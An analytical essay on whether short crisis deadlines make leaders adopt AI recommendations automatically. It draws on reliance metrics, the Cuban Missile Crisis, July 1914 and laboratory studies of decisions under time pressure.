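# Short decision time in crises and leaders' reliance on AI recommendations

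## The claim and the terms it needs

In an international crisis, a government has to decide under threat, and usually against a deadline, whether to fight, threaten, bargain or wait. Ministers, officers and intelligence services usually bring leaders assessments and proposals. Armed forces have also begun to use AI systems, which already propose targets in current wars. The time left to examine a proposal strongly affects what a leader can do with it.

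If an adviser proposes an air strike on a neighbour's missile sites and the prime minister has six days to decide, roughly what John F. Kennedy had before he announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, she can ask a second agency to interpret the same photographs, consult an ally, have a blockade planned as an alternative, and change her mind twice. If she has ten minutes, she can ask two or three questions, probably of the same adviser because he is in the room, before she accepts or rejects the proposal as it stands. The proposal could also come from an AI system that has processed more sensor data than her staff could read in a month.

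Several writers on nuclear weapons and military AI fear that when a leader has only ten minutes to decide, asking an AI for a recommendation amounts to obeying it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and that leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports a similar warning from senior Pakistani, Dutch and Chinese officers, who said at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, that people can no longer assess a battlefield fast enough to act rationally.

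The fear rests on four steps, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Crises leave leaders less time to decide.
2. Leaders with less time check less of what they hear.
3. When they check less, a recommendation turns into the decision.
4. This happens to heads of government as well as to the operators of radars and missile batteries.

The claim that crises leave less time is partly true by definition. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's high-priority goals, takes it by surprise, and restricts the time for a response. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in the dataset *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, likewise count a case as a crisis only if a state's top leaders were aware of "finite time for response". Finding time pressure in cases selected this way is not evidence that crises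 cause it, because the definition already requires it. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing instead defined a crisis by the perceived danger of war and left out limited time, an omission that Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *Crises in World Politics* (1982) criticises.

How much time leaders lose remains an open question, and the most dangerous situations need not be the most hurried. One of Hermann's examples is the autumn of 1949, when the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists were winning in China. American officials saw a grave threat, but they had months to respond, and they used them to write a long strategy paper recommending rearmament.

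### Warning time and decision time

Warning time is the interval between the first detectable sign of an event and the moment after which a response no longer has its intended effect. That moment can come well before the event itself. For example, a government that wants to fire its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them must give the order early enough for the missiles to leave their silos.

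Decision time is what the leader gets once everyone else has used their share:

decision time = warning time − (assessment + briefing + carrying out the order)

Decision time is only what remains of the warning time, so it can be very short even when the warning time looks tolerable. In a Russian missile attack on the United States, about thirty minutes would pass between launch and impact, but Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two to three minutes at best to decide.

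The leader's decision time is also very sensitive to the other terms, because it is whatever warning time is left after assessment, briefing and carrying out the order. Suppose a government has 20 minutes of warning and spends 9 on assessment, 3 on briefing and 5 on carrying out the order, which leaves the leader 3 minutes to decide. An AI system that cuts assessment to 6 minutes would double the leader's time. If an adversary instead moved its launchers close enough to shorten the warning by 3 minutes, the leader would have no time to decide.

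So AI can either shorten or lengthen decision time, and the literature is divided. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that faster warning may help but may also compress the time for interpretation and consultation. This could happen if the leader's staff, or an opponent with equally fast machines, expects an answer sooner, so that the leader gains none of the minutes saved on assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers the possibility that AI slows decisions down. An assistant that raises neglected alternatives and criticises the favourite plan takes up time, and Carnegie says this could reduce groupthink but could also let the other side gain the initiative.

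The subtraction describes real deliberation only roughly. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that the US Congress ordered, divide the process into similar parts: assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the force. They argue that leaders go back and forth between these parts, rather than moving through them in order as is usually assumed, and that a clearer view of the situation changes which options make sense. A president who questions his officers while the sensor reports are still coming in is already deciding during the assessment, so he has somewhat longer to decide than the subtraction suggests.

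Chambers and colleagues also point out that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. When decision time runs out, the leader loses an option. That loss may be terrible, but nothing forces the leader to use the option before then. I think this matters more than the overlap, since people often speak as if running out of time forced a choice.

Clock time and felt time can also differ. In June 1950 Harry Truman first met his advisers about the invasion of South Korea on a Sunday evening and committed American ground troops early that Friday. The Cuban decision took about a week. Hermann cites some evidence that the men deciding on Korea felt more hurried, relative to those deciding on Cuba, than a difference of a few days would explain. If people check less because they feel rushed, researchers need to measure that feeling, and records of it are much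 poorer than records of dates.

### Where deadlines come from

Some deadlines are physical, such as the arrival of a ballistic missile already in flight. An adversary may also set one, as Nikita Khrushchev did in November 1958 when he gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin. Leaders also set their own deadlines because they want to announce a response before the public grows restless or to strike before the other side can.

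Real cases mix these pressures. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Hermann notes, American officials were short of time because the city's supplies were dwindling and because they wanted to reassure Europeans quickly. The dwindling supplies were a physical limit, while the need for quick reassurance came from Washington's own judgement of how long its allies' confidence would last. Chambers and colleagues give a case that is harder to classify, in which American intelligence learns that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missiles out of garrison to places where they are difficult to find. North Korea decides when the missiles leave, but their departure is a deadline only for a government that wants to be able to hit them first.

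Whether and how a deadline can be relaxed depends on its source. A warhead's flight time can't be negotiated, but an adversary can let its own deadline pass, as Khrushchev did with his six-month Berlin ultimatum. A leader can also drop a self-imposed deadline. If a leader approves an unexamined recommendation to meet a self-imposed deadline, the shortage of time explains less of that decision than it seems to.

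### Consultation, deference and automatic adoption

A decision aid is any system, whether AI or older automation, that classifies a situation or recommends an action to a person who formally decides. Suppose a decision aid classifies a neighbouring country's missile fuelling as preparation for an attack and recommends that the prime minister strike now. She consults the aid if she weighs its recommendation against other evidence and options, for instance by asking whether the neighbour has also moved its troops. She defers to it if she thinks the fuelling is an exercise but gives the aid's classification more weight than her own judgment. Automatic adoption is the extreme form of deference, in which she accepts the recommendation without any check that could have led her to reject it, even if she is briefed first.

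From outside, all three can look the same, because all three can end in an order to strike. Agreement proves very little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition:

reliance = P(the person follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own)

Reliance is undefined when a leader's unaided choice matches the machine's recommendation. Suppose two leaders each end up with the recommendation in 90 of 100 decisions, so that counting agreements cannot distinguish them. The first would have made the same choice unaided in 88 decisions and gave way in 2 of the 12 disagreements, so her reliance is 2/12, or 17 percent. The second would have made the same choice unaided in only 40 decisions and gave way in 50 of the 60 disagreements, so her reliance is 83 percent.

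If one also knows who was right, the disagreements become more informative. This table simplifies one in Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI:

| Leader's first judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Nothing about deference |
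| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the leader |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The leader ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The leader resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice displaced a better judgement |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Researchers disagree |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and the fifth row is the clearest instance. One common scoring method also counts the last row as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves it out because the person may simply have stuck to her own mistake. Of the 22 studies, ten used each of these methods and two used a third method, so the same behaviour can produce different over-reliance figures in two experiments.

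Even the fifth row does not show automatic adoption, because a leader can examine bad advice carefully and still be fooled. To call her acceptance automatic, we need to know what she examined and whether anything she might have seen there would have stopped her from accepting the advice.

A more serious difficulty with applying these measures to crises is that they require a first judgement, made before the advice arrives. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people worked through the task themselves, then saw the AI's answer, and then could revise their own. Guo and colleagues assume something similar. A leader with ten minutes to decide may never form a first judgement, because the first assessment of the situation she hears is the AI's. The standard experiment lets people form their own judgement first, which a short deadline is likely to prevent, so it may understate the problem. In historical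 cases, the best substitutes are advice that later proved wrong and good evidence that the leader was inclined to do something else.

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a version of this that starts earlier. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In Talbert's triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander sees one target and can only approve or refuse it. Telling him to be more sceptical does not help much, since he cannot weigh options he never saw. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, relies more on examples than on measurements, but does show how a leader might check everything on the screen without ever choosing between alternatives.

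### What happens when a leader cannot check

A leader who cannot check an AI's recommendation can reject it, so less checking does not automatically lead to adoption. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the choice with a maze. If an AI draws a path to the exit, a person can trace it in seconds. If the AI only says that a path exists, the person has to solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or disregard it. Their survey covers 29 experimental tasks in which an AI explained its advice. The explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, the same five in which it clearly helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

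A leader cannot verify a recommendation to go to war as completely as a path through a maze. The leader might verify parts of it, such as whether a radar really reported an object, but neither ten minutes nor six days is enough to verify that the adversary will back down after a strike. Extra time allows for other opinions and second thoughts, which are worth having, but the adversary's response remains uncertain. Evidence is needed to determine why a hurried leader would trust the recommendation rather than disregard it. The obvious candidates are the machine's reputation and the lack of any worked-out alternative.

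Leaders can adopt an AI's recommendations automatically without delegating decisions to it, because they can keep the authority to decide and still approve whatever it recommends. The claim is therefore compatible with leaders refusing to delegate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to an AI, and Carnegie also expects reluctance to delegate the final choice. As a prediction about formal delegation, this seems right to me. Still, a leader who feels that a decision is hers may insist on checks that a radar operator would skip. The laboratory evidence can hardly settle whether leaders would do so, because the subjects were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

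### When reliance is sensible

Deferring to an AI is not a fault in itself. Fok and Weld imagine a task at which a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent. A person who is unsure should follow the AI, and that is still the right choice in the rare case when the AI turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the strategy was good given what the person could know, not by the outcome. The argument is stronger when time is short, because people then do worse on their own.

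It depends, though, on the AI's record applying to the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but fails on snow. Experienced photographers recognise the snow and override the setting. A crisis between nuclear powers is about as far from ordinary cases as a system could get, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have no chance to notice what is unusual about it.

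The other condition concerns what a mistake costs. If the leader cares only about expected losses, she should act on a recommendation to strike when the probability that it is right exceeds

cost of striking wrongly / (cost of striking wrongly + cost of waiting wrongly)

If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a mistaken wait, a leader should strike only when the probability that striking is right exceeds 90 percent. A machine whose recommendations to strike are right 80 percent of the time may be a far better judge than a leader who is right 60 percent of the time, but she should still refuse to strike on its recommendation alone. The threshold is much lower for a battery defending a ship against missiles. If a wasted interceptor is a tenth as bad as a missed attack, firing makes sense when the probability of an attack is above about 9 percent, and Talbert accepts that machines may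 have to act faster than people in this case. The threshold changes again if the object on the radar might be a friendly aircraft.

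## July 1914 and October 1962: short and long deliberation compared

John F. Kennedy's deliberations over Cuba are the usual example of how time can help a leader decide well. He made this point himself in a television interview on 17 December 1962, published by the American Presidency Project as *After Two Years* (1962). He recalled that about fifteen people had advised him over five or six days and had frequently changed their views. If he had had to decide a day after he saw the photographs, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

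Writers on crises often compare July 1914 with October 1962, because in 1914 the governments of Europe went from an ultimatum to a general war in twelve days. If time made the difference, the records should show how Kennedy and his advisers used it and what the leaders of 1914 were unable to do because they had too little.

### From the air strike to the blockade

On Sunday 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in western Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on Tuesday morning. According to *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Sherwin, 2020), he met fourteen handpicked advisers, later known as the ExCom, and agreed with them that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade the island. After lunch he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that he supposed the alternatives were to destroy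 the weapons from the air or disable them some other way. Stevenson asked him to look for a peaceful solution first.

Kennedy secretly recorded that evening's meeting, and the transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (University of Virginia Press), shows how much his advisers checked the evidence even on the first day. General Marshall Carter of the CIA said the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how anyone knew what these missiles were. Carter described the evidence but said he would need to bring in his analysts for a full account. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had tried that day to prove that they were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. The group still left without correcting Carter's mistaken statement that the missiles probably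 used solid fuel. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) describes them as liquid-fuelled.

The military advisers did not press for speed that evening. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted two or three more days of photographs ("no hurry in our book") and then "one hard crack" at everything that threatened the United States, including aircraft. Even a strike on the missiles alone could not begin before Saturday. Edwin Martin of the State Department suggested telling Fidel Castro what the Americans knew and giving him 24 hours to respond. McNamara outlined a middle course between diplomacy and attack, which combined a blockade against further weapons with open surveillance.

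George writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that one of Kennedy's first decisions was to use all the time available. On Tuesday, when the only options briefly seemed to be bombing the missiles or accepting them, Kennedy asked for other ideas and took care not to steer his advisers toward his own leaning. McNamara developed the blockade option on Wednesday. Kennedy was still attracted to an air strike that day, and support for it among his advisers faded only gradually.

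On Friday the Joint Chiefs pressed Kennedy for a surprise attack. In Sherwin's account, Kennedy warned them early in the meeting that an attack would give Nikita Khrushchev a clear opening to take West Berlin, and that the United States would then have only nuclear weapons to answer with. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, later assured him that the Soviet Union would not respond. Kennedy thought it would have to, because the attack would destroy its missiles and kill many Russians.

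The decisive meeting took place on Saturday afternoon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Taylor and Bundy argued for the air strike because more missiles would become operational each day. McNamara answered that the strike would miss some of the missiles and kill thousands of Soviet soldiers. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, suggested a blockade first and an air strike if it failed. The president chose the blockade and told his staff to make sure he could also order a strike within 48 to 72 hours.

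President Kennedy kept questioning the air strike. On Sunday morning he asked the officers who would carry it out what it could achieve, and Taylor said they could at best destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Teaching American History, 1962) records that the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of those on the island, so even the best case would probably have destroyed no more than 54 percent of the total. Taylor and McNamara expected further strikes and then, inevitably, an invasion. Robert Kennedy objected that the air strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack".

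The estimates had changed a good deal in five days:

| | Tuesday 16 October | Sunday 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Known missile sites | 3 | 8 or 9 |
| Missiles thought to be in Cuba | 16, possibly 24 | about 48, of which some 30 located |
| Readiness | all within two weeks, one perhaps sooner | 8 to 12 operational |
| Expected result of an air strike | "a great majority" of the targets | at best 90 percent of the known missiles |

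The pilots would probably have received most of the new targets in the table even if Kennedy had decided on Tuesday to strike, because no aircraft would have attacked before Saturday and the reconnaissance flights would have continued in the meantime.

Advisers also raised many of the objections from the start. On Tuesday evening Taylor said that the air force would never destroy everything, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, warned that the Soviet Union would almost certainly retaliate somewhere and that the Western alliance might crumble. Kennedy and his advisers still leaned towards a strike, because the only alternatives anyone had worked out were talking to Khrushchev or doing nothing, and Kennedy rejected both. The extra days gave McNamara and others time to turn a few sentences about a blockade into a plan that Kennedy could choose.

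If Kennedy had ordered the strike on Tuesday, he would not have been deferring to anyone, because he favoured it himself. Reliance, in the sense used earlier, requires the leader and the adviser to disagree. A one-day deadline would instead have locked in the first idea that almost everyone in the room had. That danger exists without a decision aid, but an aid that recommended the same strike would have made the idea harder to give up.

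On Monday 22 October, shortly before his speech to the nation, Kennedy showed the evidence to leading members of Congress, and several of them preferred a different course. He said in December that they would probably have come to his view if they had had five days to consider the alternatives. They form a rough control group because they were experienced politicians meeting the problem for the first time, much as he had been the previous Tuesday. But they did not have to answer for the result, and nobody can test his guess.

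### What the six days depended on, and what they cost

While neither Khrushchev nor the American public knew that the US government had found the missiles, nobody outside the government could set Kennedy a deadline. He protected the secret by keeping to his schedule, which included a lunch for the crown prince of Libya on Tuesday and a campaign trip for his party later in the week. On Saturday he pretended to have a cold as an excuse to return to Washington.

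The long deliberation also depended on the missiles being unfinished. According to George, experts estimated that they would be ready to fire in about ten days. That margin was partly luck. On 10 September senior officials had decided to avoid flights over western Cuba, and they reversed the decision just in time for the flight of 14 October. Photographs taken a few weeks later would have shown finished missiles, and Kennedy might have had to decide in a day or two.

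Carter's estimate of two weeks was too optimistic for some of the sites. Welch and Blight cite a CIA memorandum of 19 October, three days after he gave it, that reported two of the three medium-range sites as already operational. Soviet crews kept working while Kennedy deliberated, and by Sunday the CIA thought that the 8 to 12 operational missiles could fire at two and a half to four hours' notice. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, feared that missiles in Cuba would cut the warning time for American bombers in the south-eastern states from fifteen minutes to two or three.

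Kennedy himself pointed out this drawback on Saturday, noting that the Soviets could go on installing whatever had already arrived. A blockade would stop ships but would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. George sees this as the critical gap in the deliberations. After seven days of what he calls feverish planning, the ExCom had thought mostly about the first move and had not settled how to make Khrushchev take the missiles away.

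### The decisions of 27 October

The two governments had to settle their differences quickly. On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent a letter suggesting that he could remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev sent a second letter demanding that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Welch and Blight recount that on the same day a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, Soviet ships moved towards the blockade line again, and a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot.

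The ExCom met that afternoon and decided to accept the first letter and ignore the second. At 7:45 that evening, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day, and privately assured him that the missiles in Turkey would soon be gone. Word of Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington at nine on Sunday morning. The two governments had been negotiating by letters and radio broadcasts, and the following year they set up a direct line.

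One decision that Saturday bears closely on whether a hurried leader adopts his advisers' recommendations. Four days earlier, the ExCom had agreed that if an anti-aircraft site shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site. When a U-2 was shot down and its pilot killed, the plan needed only Kennedy's approval, and some of his advisers wanted to carry it out. Kennedy held it back, although he had hours rather than days to decide and had to answer for the pilot's death.

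This counts against any simple rule that short deadlines turn recommendations into decisions. But by 27 October Kennedy had been hearing arguments about air strikes for eleven days and had formed his own view of where strikes would lead, so this was hardly a case of short deliberation in the usual sense. Severe stress impairs judgement, and George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, adds that leaders can recover from a first bad reaction if events leave them time. Kennedy had had that time. A president who received the same four pieces of news on the first day of a crisis might well have approved the attack.

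### Ultimatums and timetables in July 1914

The July crisis was slow at first. A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, and Vienna took until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum. Those 25 days are almost twice as long as the Cuban crisis, measured from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles. Austria-Hungary then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply, which left Russia, France and Britain about the same time to agree on a response.

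The other governments had not used the earlier weeks, because most of their leaders did not think they were in a crisis. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes a senior British diplomat who expected the trouble to pass. On 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany still thought that Serbia's conciliatory reply had removed every reason for war.

From then on, the army staffs set the deadlines. To mobilise, a country had to call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by rail on a schedule that officers had spent years preparing. Germany planned to defeat France quickly, before the slower Russian army was ready in the east, so each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not weakened the plan. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop on 31 July and declared war on 1 August.

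Tsar Nicholas II would have preferred to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but the Russian generals had no plan for that. One of them, Dobrorolski, wrote that once the moment had been chosen "there is no going back". But Nicholas had already withdrawn an order for general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July. Holsti recounts that after the foreign minister persuaded the Tsar to change his mind the next day, the minister told the chief of staff to give the orders, smash his telephone and disappear until evening. The hurry was partly deliberate, because the minister wanted to leave the Tsar no time for second thoughts.

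The clearest conflict between a leader and a ready-made plan came in Berlin on 1 August. A telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke refused, saying, "An army of a million cannot be improvised." He said the troops would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies, and that the army could advance only as planned, strong in the west and weak in the east.

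The Kaiser had only one prepared option because in 1913, during peacetime, his own General Staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern deployment. It was also hard for him to check whether Moltke was right. After the war General von Staab, who had worked on the army's railways, wrote a book to show that trains could have taken four of the seven German armies east by the middle of August. With a week to decide, Wilhelm could have put the question to the railway staff, but he had only an evening.

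Wilhelm still ordered a halt to the advance into Luxembourg, the first step of the western plan, which left Moltke in despair. Late that night London made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked. The western plan went ahead because the offer had collapsed. The episode shows how having a single prepared plan can leave a leader arguing with his staff about whether an alternative is even possible, but it does not show who would have won the argument.

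### Holsti's measurements

Holsti studied whether the leaders of 1914 felt short of time. He coded the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Britain and Russia for how often their leaders treated time as a factor in policy. Because they wrote far more in the last days than in the first weeks, he divided the crisis into twelve periods with about the same volume of documents in each. He ranked the periods by how often time came up, adjusted for volume, and tested whether those from 29 July to 4 August ranked above those from the month before. He also compared how leaders described the choices open to their own country, its allies and its adversaries. He reports a reliability of 0.87 between coders.

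Time became more prominent as the crisis grew worse, and leaders tended to say that they had no choice but their opponents did. "Then I must mobilize too!" Wilhelm wrote about the Russian preparations, while he told Nicholas that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster. Leaders who expect to be blamed for a war have a motive to write such things. Holsti checked for this and found much the same pattern in the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams.

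If each of two leaders believes that only the other can still stop, neither will look for a way to stop, which is worse than ordinary haste. In 1914, Holsti adds, no state could have crippled another's forces with a sudden attack, yet during the last week leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. He concludes that the ability to wait helps only if leaders expect to gain by waiting and think that the adversary expects the same. By this reasoning, a few more days might have changed little.

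Holsti later studied October 1962 in the same way. According to Paul's summary of the comparison in *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (1995), time became more salient to the leaders as the crises intensified, and they thought more about the immediate future and less about the distant one. Holsti called time pressure probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis". The comparison is good evidence that crises make leaders feel hurried, but much weaker evidence about the effects of that hurry, because one crisis ended in a world war and the other in a settlement. Leaders also mention time more often when a real deadline is close, so a count of such mentions cannot distinguish leaders who feel rushed from those who accurately judge that they have little time.

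### How much two crises can show

The two crises differed in more than the time available. Five great powers with interlocking alliances went to war in 1914, whereas two governments, both with nuclear weapons, controlled most of what happened in 1962. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) attributes the choices of ExCom members to whether the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, points to perceived intentions. He found in British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914 that each side increasingly exaggerated the other's drive for power and played down its own, which raised the sense of threat. He contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers from 1962.

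Either explanation could account for peace in 1962 even if the extra time made no difference. But they explain less well why Kennedy leaned towards bombing on Tuesday and chose the blockade on Saturday, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons on both days. Comparing Kennedy's positions on those two days removes most of the differences between 1914 and 1962, and it is the best evidence here that time mattered. It isn't conclusive, because Friday's news that some missiles were already operational may have been enough to make him more cautious. In that case, the extra days helped more by bringing new information than by allowing more discussion.

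Historians have good reason to distrust the story that Kennedy handled the crisis wisely by taking his time. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how his former staff wrote most of the early accounts. Robert Kennedy drafted the best known, *Thirteen Days*, to help his own run for president, and Kennedy's speechwriter edited it heavily. Recent historians tend to see the crisis as a dangerous draw that both sides reached through miscalculation, a late compromise and luck. The tapes remove some of this doubt, because they record the leaning towards an air strike and the arguments against it as people made them, and nearly everyone in the room was unaware of the recording. But Kennedy knew, and may have spoken with posterity in mind.

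Six days of questioning also failed to uncover the most important fact. According to Sherwin, the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not found, and about four times as many troops as the 10,000 the CIA estimated. He concludes that the invasion most advisers favoured would have started a nuclear war, which is too certain because nobody knows whether the Soviet commanders would have fired the weapons. But a president who reasoned perfectly from what his staff knew could still have ordered the invasion.

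The blockade protected Kennedy from an error that nobody had noticed, because it was reversible. He could tighten it, lift it or follow it with an air strike, but he could not have taken back a bombing raid. In December he said its advantage was that it started at a minimum and left other steps open. This suggests that some of the credit usually given to the six days of deliberation belongs to the option he chose. A leader with one hour could also choose a blockade if someone had already planned it. In October 1962 the plan did not exist on the first day, and Kennedy needed the time to get one.

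*Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) argues, more fundamentally, that the two governments went to the brink of nuclear war over relatively minor strategic and political gains. If this is right, the ExCom spent most of its week on the wrong question. Kennedy decided within hours that the missiles had to go, and his advisers then argued mainly about how to remove them. They did give some thought to leaving the missiles in place. McNamara suggested early on that a missile was a missile wherever it stood, and on Friday Kennedy told the Chiefs that the missiles in Cuba did not add much to the danger. When the army's chief of staff asked whether he was questioning if they should do anything at all, he said yes. But the first day's conclusion that the United States must act was never reversed in later meetings.

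Long deliberation can also go badly throughout. Kennedy's own example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in April 1961. The CIA developed the plan over his first months in office, and Morgan writes that Kennedy never liked it but failed to challenge its assumptions and let it proceed. Kennedy recalled that his advisers had been unanimous and wrong. In 1914, 25 days of deliberation in Vienna produced the ultimatum to Serbia.

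Leaders can feel rushed even when they have months to decide. In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, General Colin Powell argued for containing Iraq by economic and military pressure, which might have taken a year or two. President George H. W. Bush replied, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy," because he expected support at home and among allies to fade. Paul calls this intermediate time pressure and thinks it can last up to about three years. All of his main cases ended in war, so they cannot show how often leaders under such pressure let the chance to act pass. Counting crises by length would not show whether haste leads to attack either, because an early attack cuts deliberation short, so short crises would look dangerous even if haste had nothing to do with the attack.

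## Experiments on judgement under stress and time limits

Historical crises differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a short deadline. In a laboratory, researchers can give the same person similar choices with and without a time limit and compare the decisions. Participants in the experiments below had no decision aid, so the results show how a deadline affects unaided judgement.

A crisis gives leaders less time to decide, and it also frightens or angers them. Either effect could make them check an AI's recommendations less, but the remedies differ. Earlier warning helps a leader who lacks time to read and ask questions, though it may do little for one who is too agitated to use the time she has.

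### What people drop when time is short

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson had students choose among gambles on a computer screen. Each choice offered four gambles, each with four possible outcomes, and the probabilities were the same across gambles. Every number was hidden in a box that opened only while the student held the cursor on it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, for how long and in what order. At the end, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money, up to $9.99.

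One of the choices is shown here, with the expected value of each gamble added:

| | 2% chance | 56% chance | 1% chance | 41% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1.89 | $6.77 | $2.92 | $5.62 | $6.16 |
| Gamble 2 | $4.31 | $2.77 | $7.13 | $2.46 | $2.72 |
| Gamble 3 | $3.24 | $8.10 | $4.94 | $1.83 | $5.40 |
| Gamble 4 | $9.07 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $4.21 | $5.84 |

A student who weighs every outcome multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results and picks Gamble 1. A student in a hurry might look only at the most likely outcome and pick Gamble 3, because it pays $8.10 in that case. That student would miss that Gamble 3 pays $1.83 in the outcome with a 41 percent chance, and would give up 76 cents on average.

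One shortcut that works here is a rule psychologists call elimination by aspects. Suppose the student rejects any gamble that pays less than $5 in the most likely outcome, and then any remaining gamble that pays less than $5 in the next most likely outcome. The first step removes Gamble 2 and the second removes Gambles 3 and 4, which leaves Gamble 1.

Payne and colleagues also simulated ten decision rules on a computer. They counted each rule's elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and in the strictest condition they stopped the rule after 50 steps. They scored the result as

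relative accuracy = (value of the chosen option − value of a random choice) / (value of the best option − value of a random choice)

The best choice scores 1 and random choice averages 0. In the example, Gamble 3 scores (5.40 − 5.03) / (6.16 − 5.03), or about 0.33. These are the simulated scores for five of the rules on problems like the one above, where some outcomes are much likelier than others:

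| Rule | Steps needed without a limit | Accuracy without a limit | Accuracy after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 85 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Look only at the likeliest outcome | 60 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Take the first option that is good enough | 49 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Weighing everything does badly under the time limit because it means examining each option thoroughly before turning to the next, and time may run out before the last. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure a quick look at every option beats a thorough look at some. If that carries over to crises, a leader with ten minutes should not spend nine of them questioning her staff about the only plan proposed.

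The students' behavior changed in the same direction. Sixteen of them had 15 seconds to make choices that had taken people about 50 seconds in pilot tests. They opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent half a second on each instead of two-thirds of a second. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, 40 percent instead of 37, and tended to compare the gambles one outcome at a time rather than study each gamble as a whole. Another ten students, who had 25 seconds, also worked faster and perhaps narrowed their attention a little, but did not change their method.

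Payne and colleagues suggest from this comparison that, as a deadline tightens, people first work faster, then drop the less important information, and finally switch to a simpler rule. The evidence for this order is thin. It comes from 26 students in two separate groups, and the change of method at 15 seconds just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on the main measure. Pachur (2022) cites later experiments in which people under time pressure also relied more on simple rules. Those experiments support the switch, but not necessarily the order.

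The 15-second limit lowered the students' average accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but the whole loss came in the first half of the session, when they scored 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. In the second half they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, so a few minutes of practice had removed the limit's effect on accuracy. A head of government who has to answer a missile warning has not had this kind of practice and will probably never get it.

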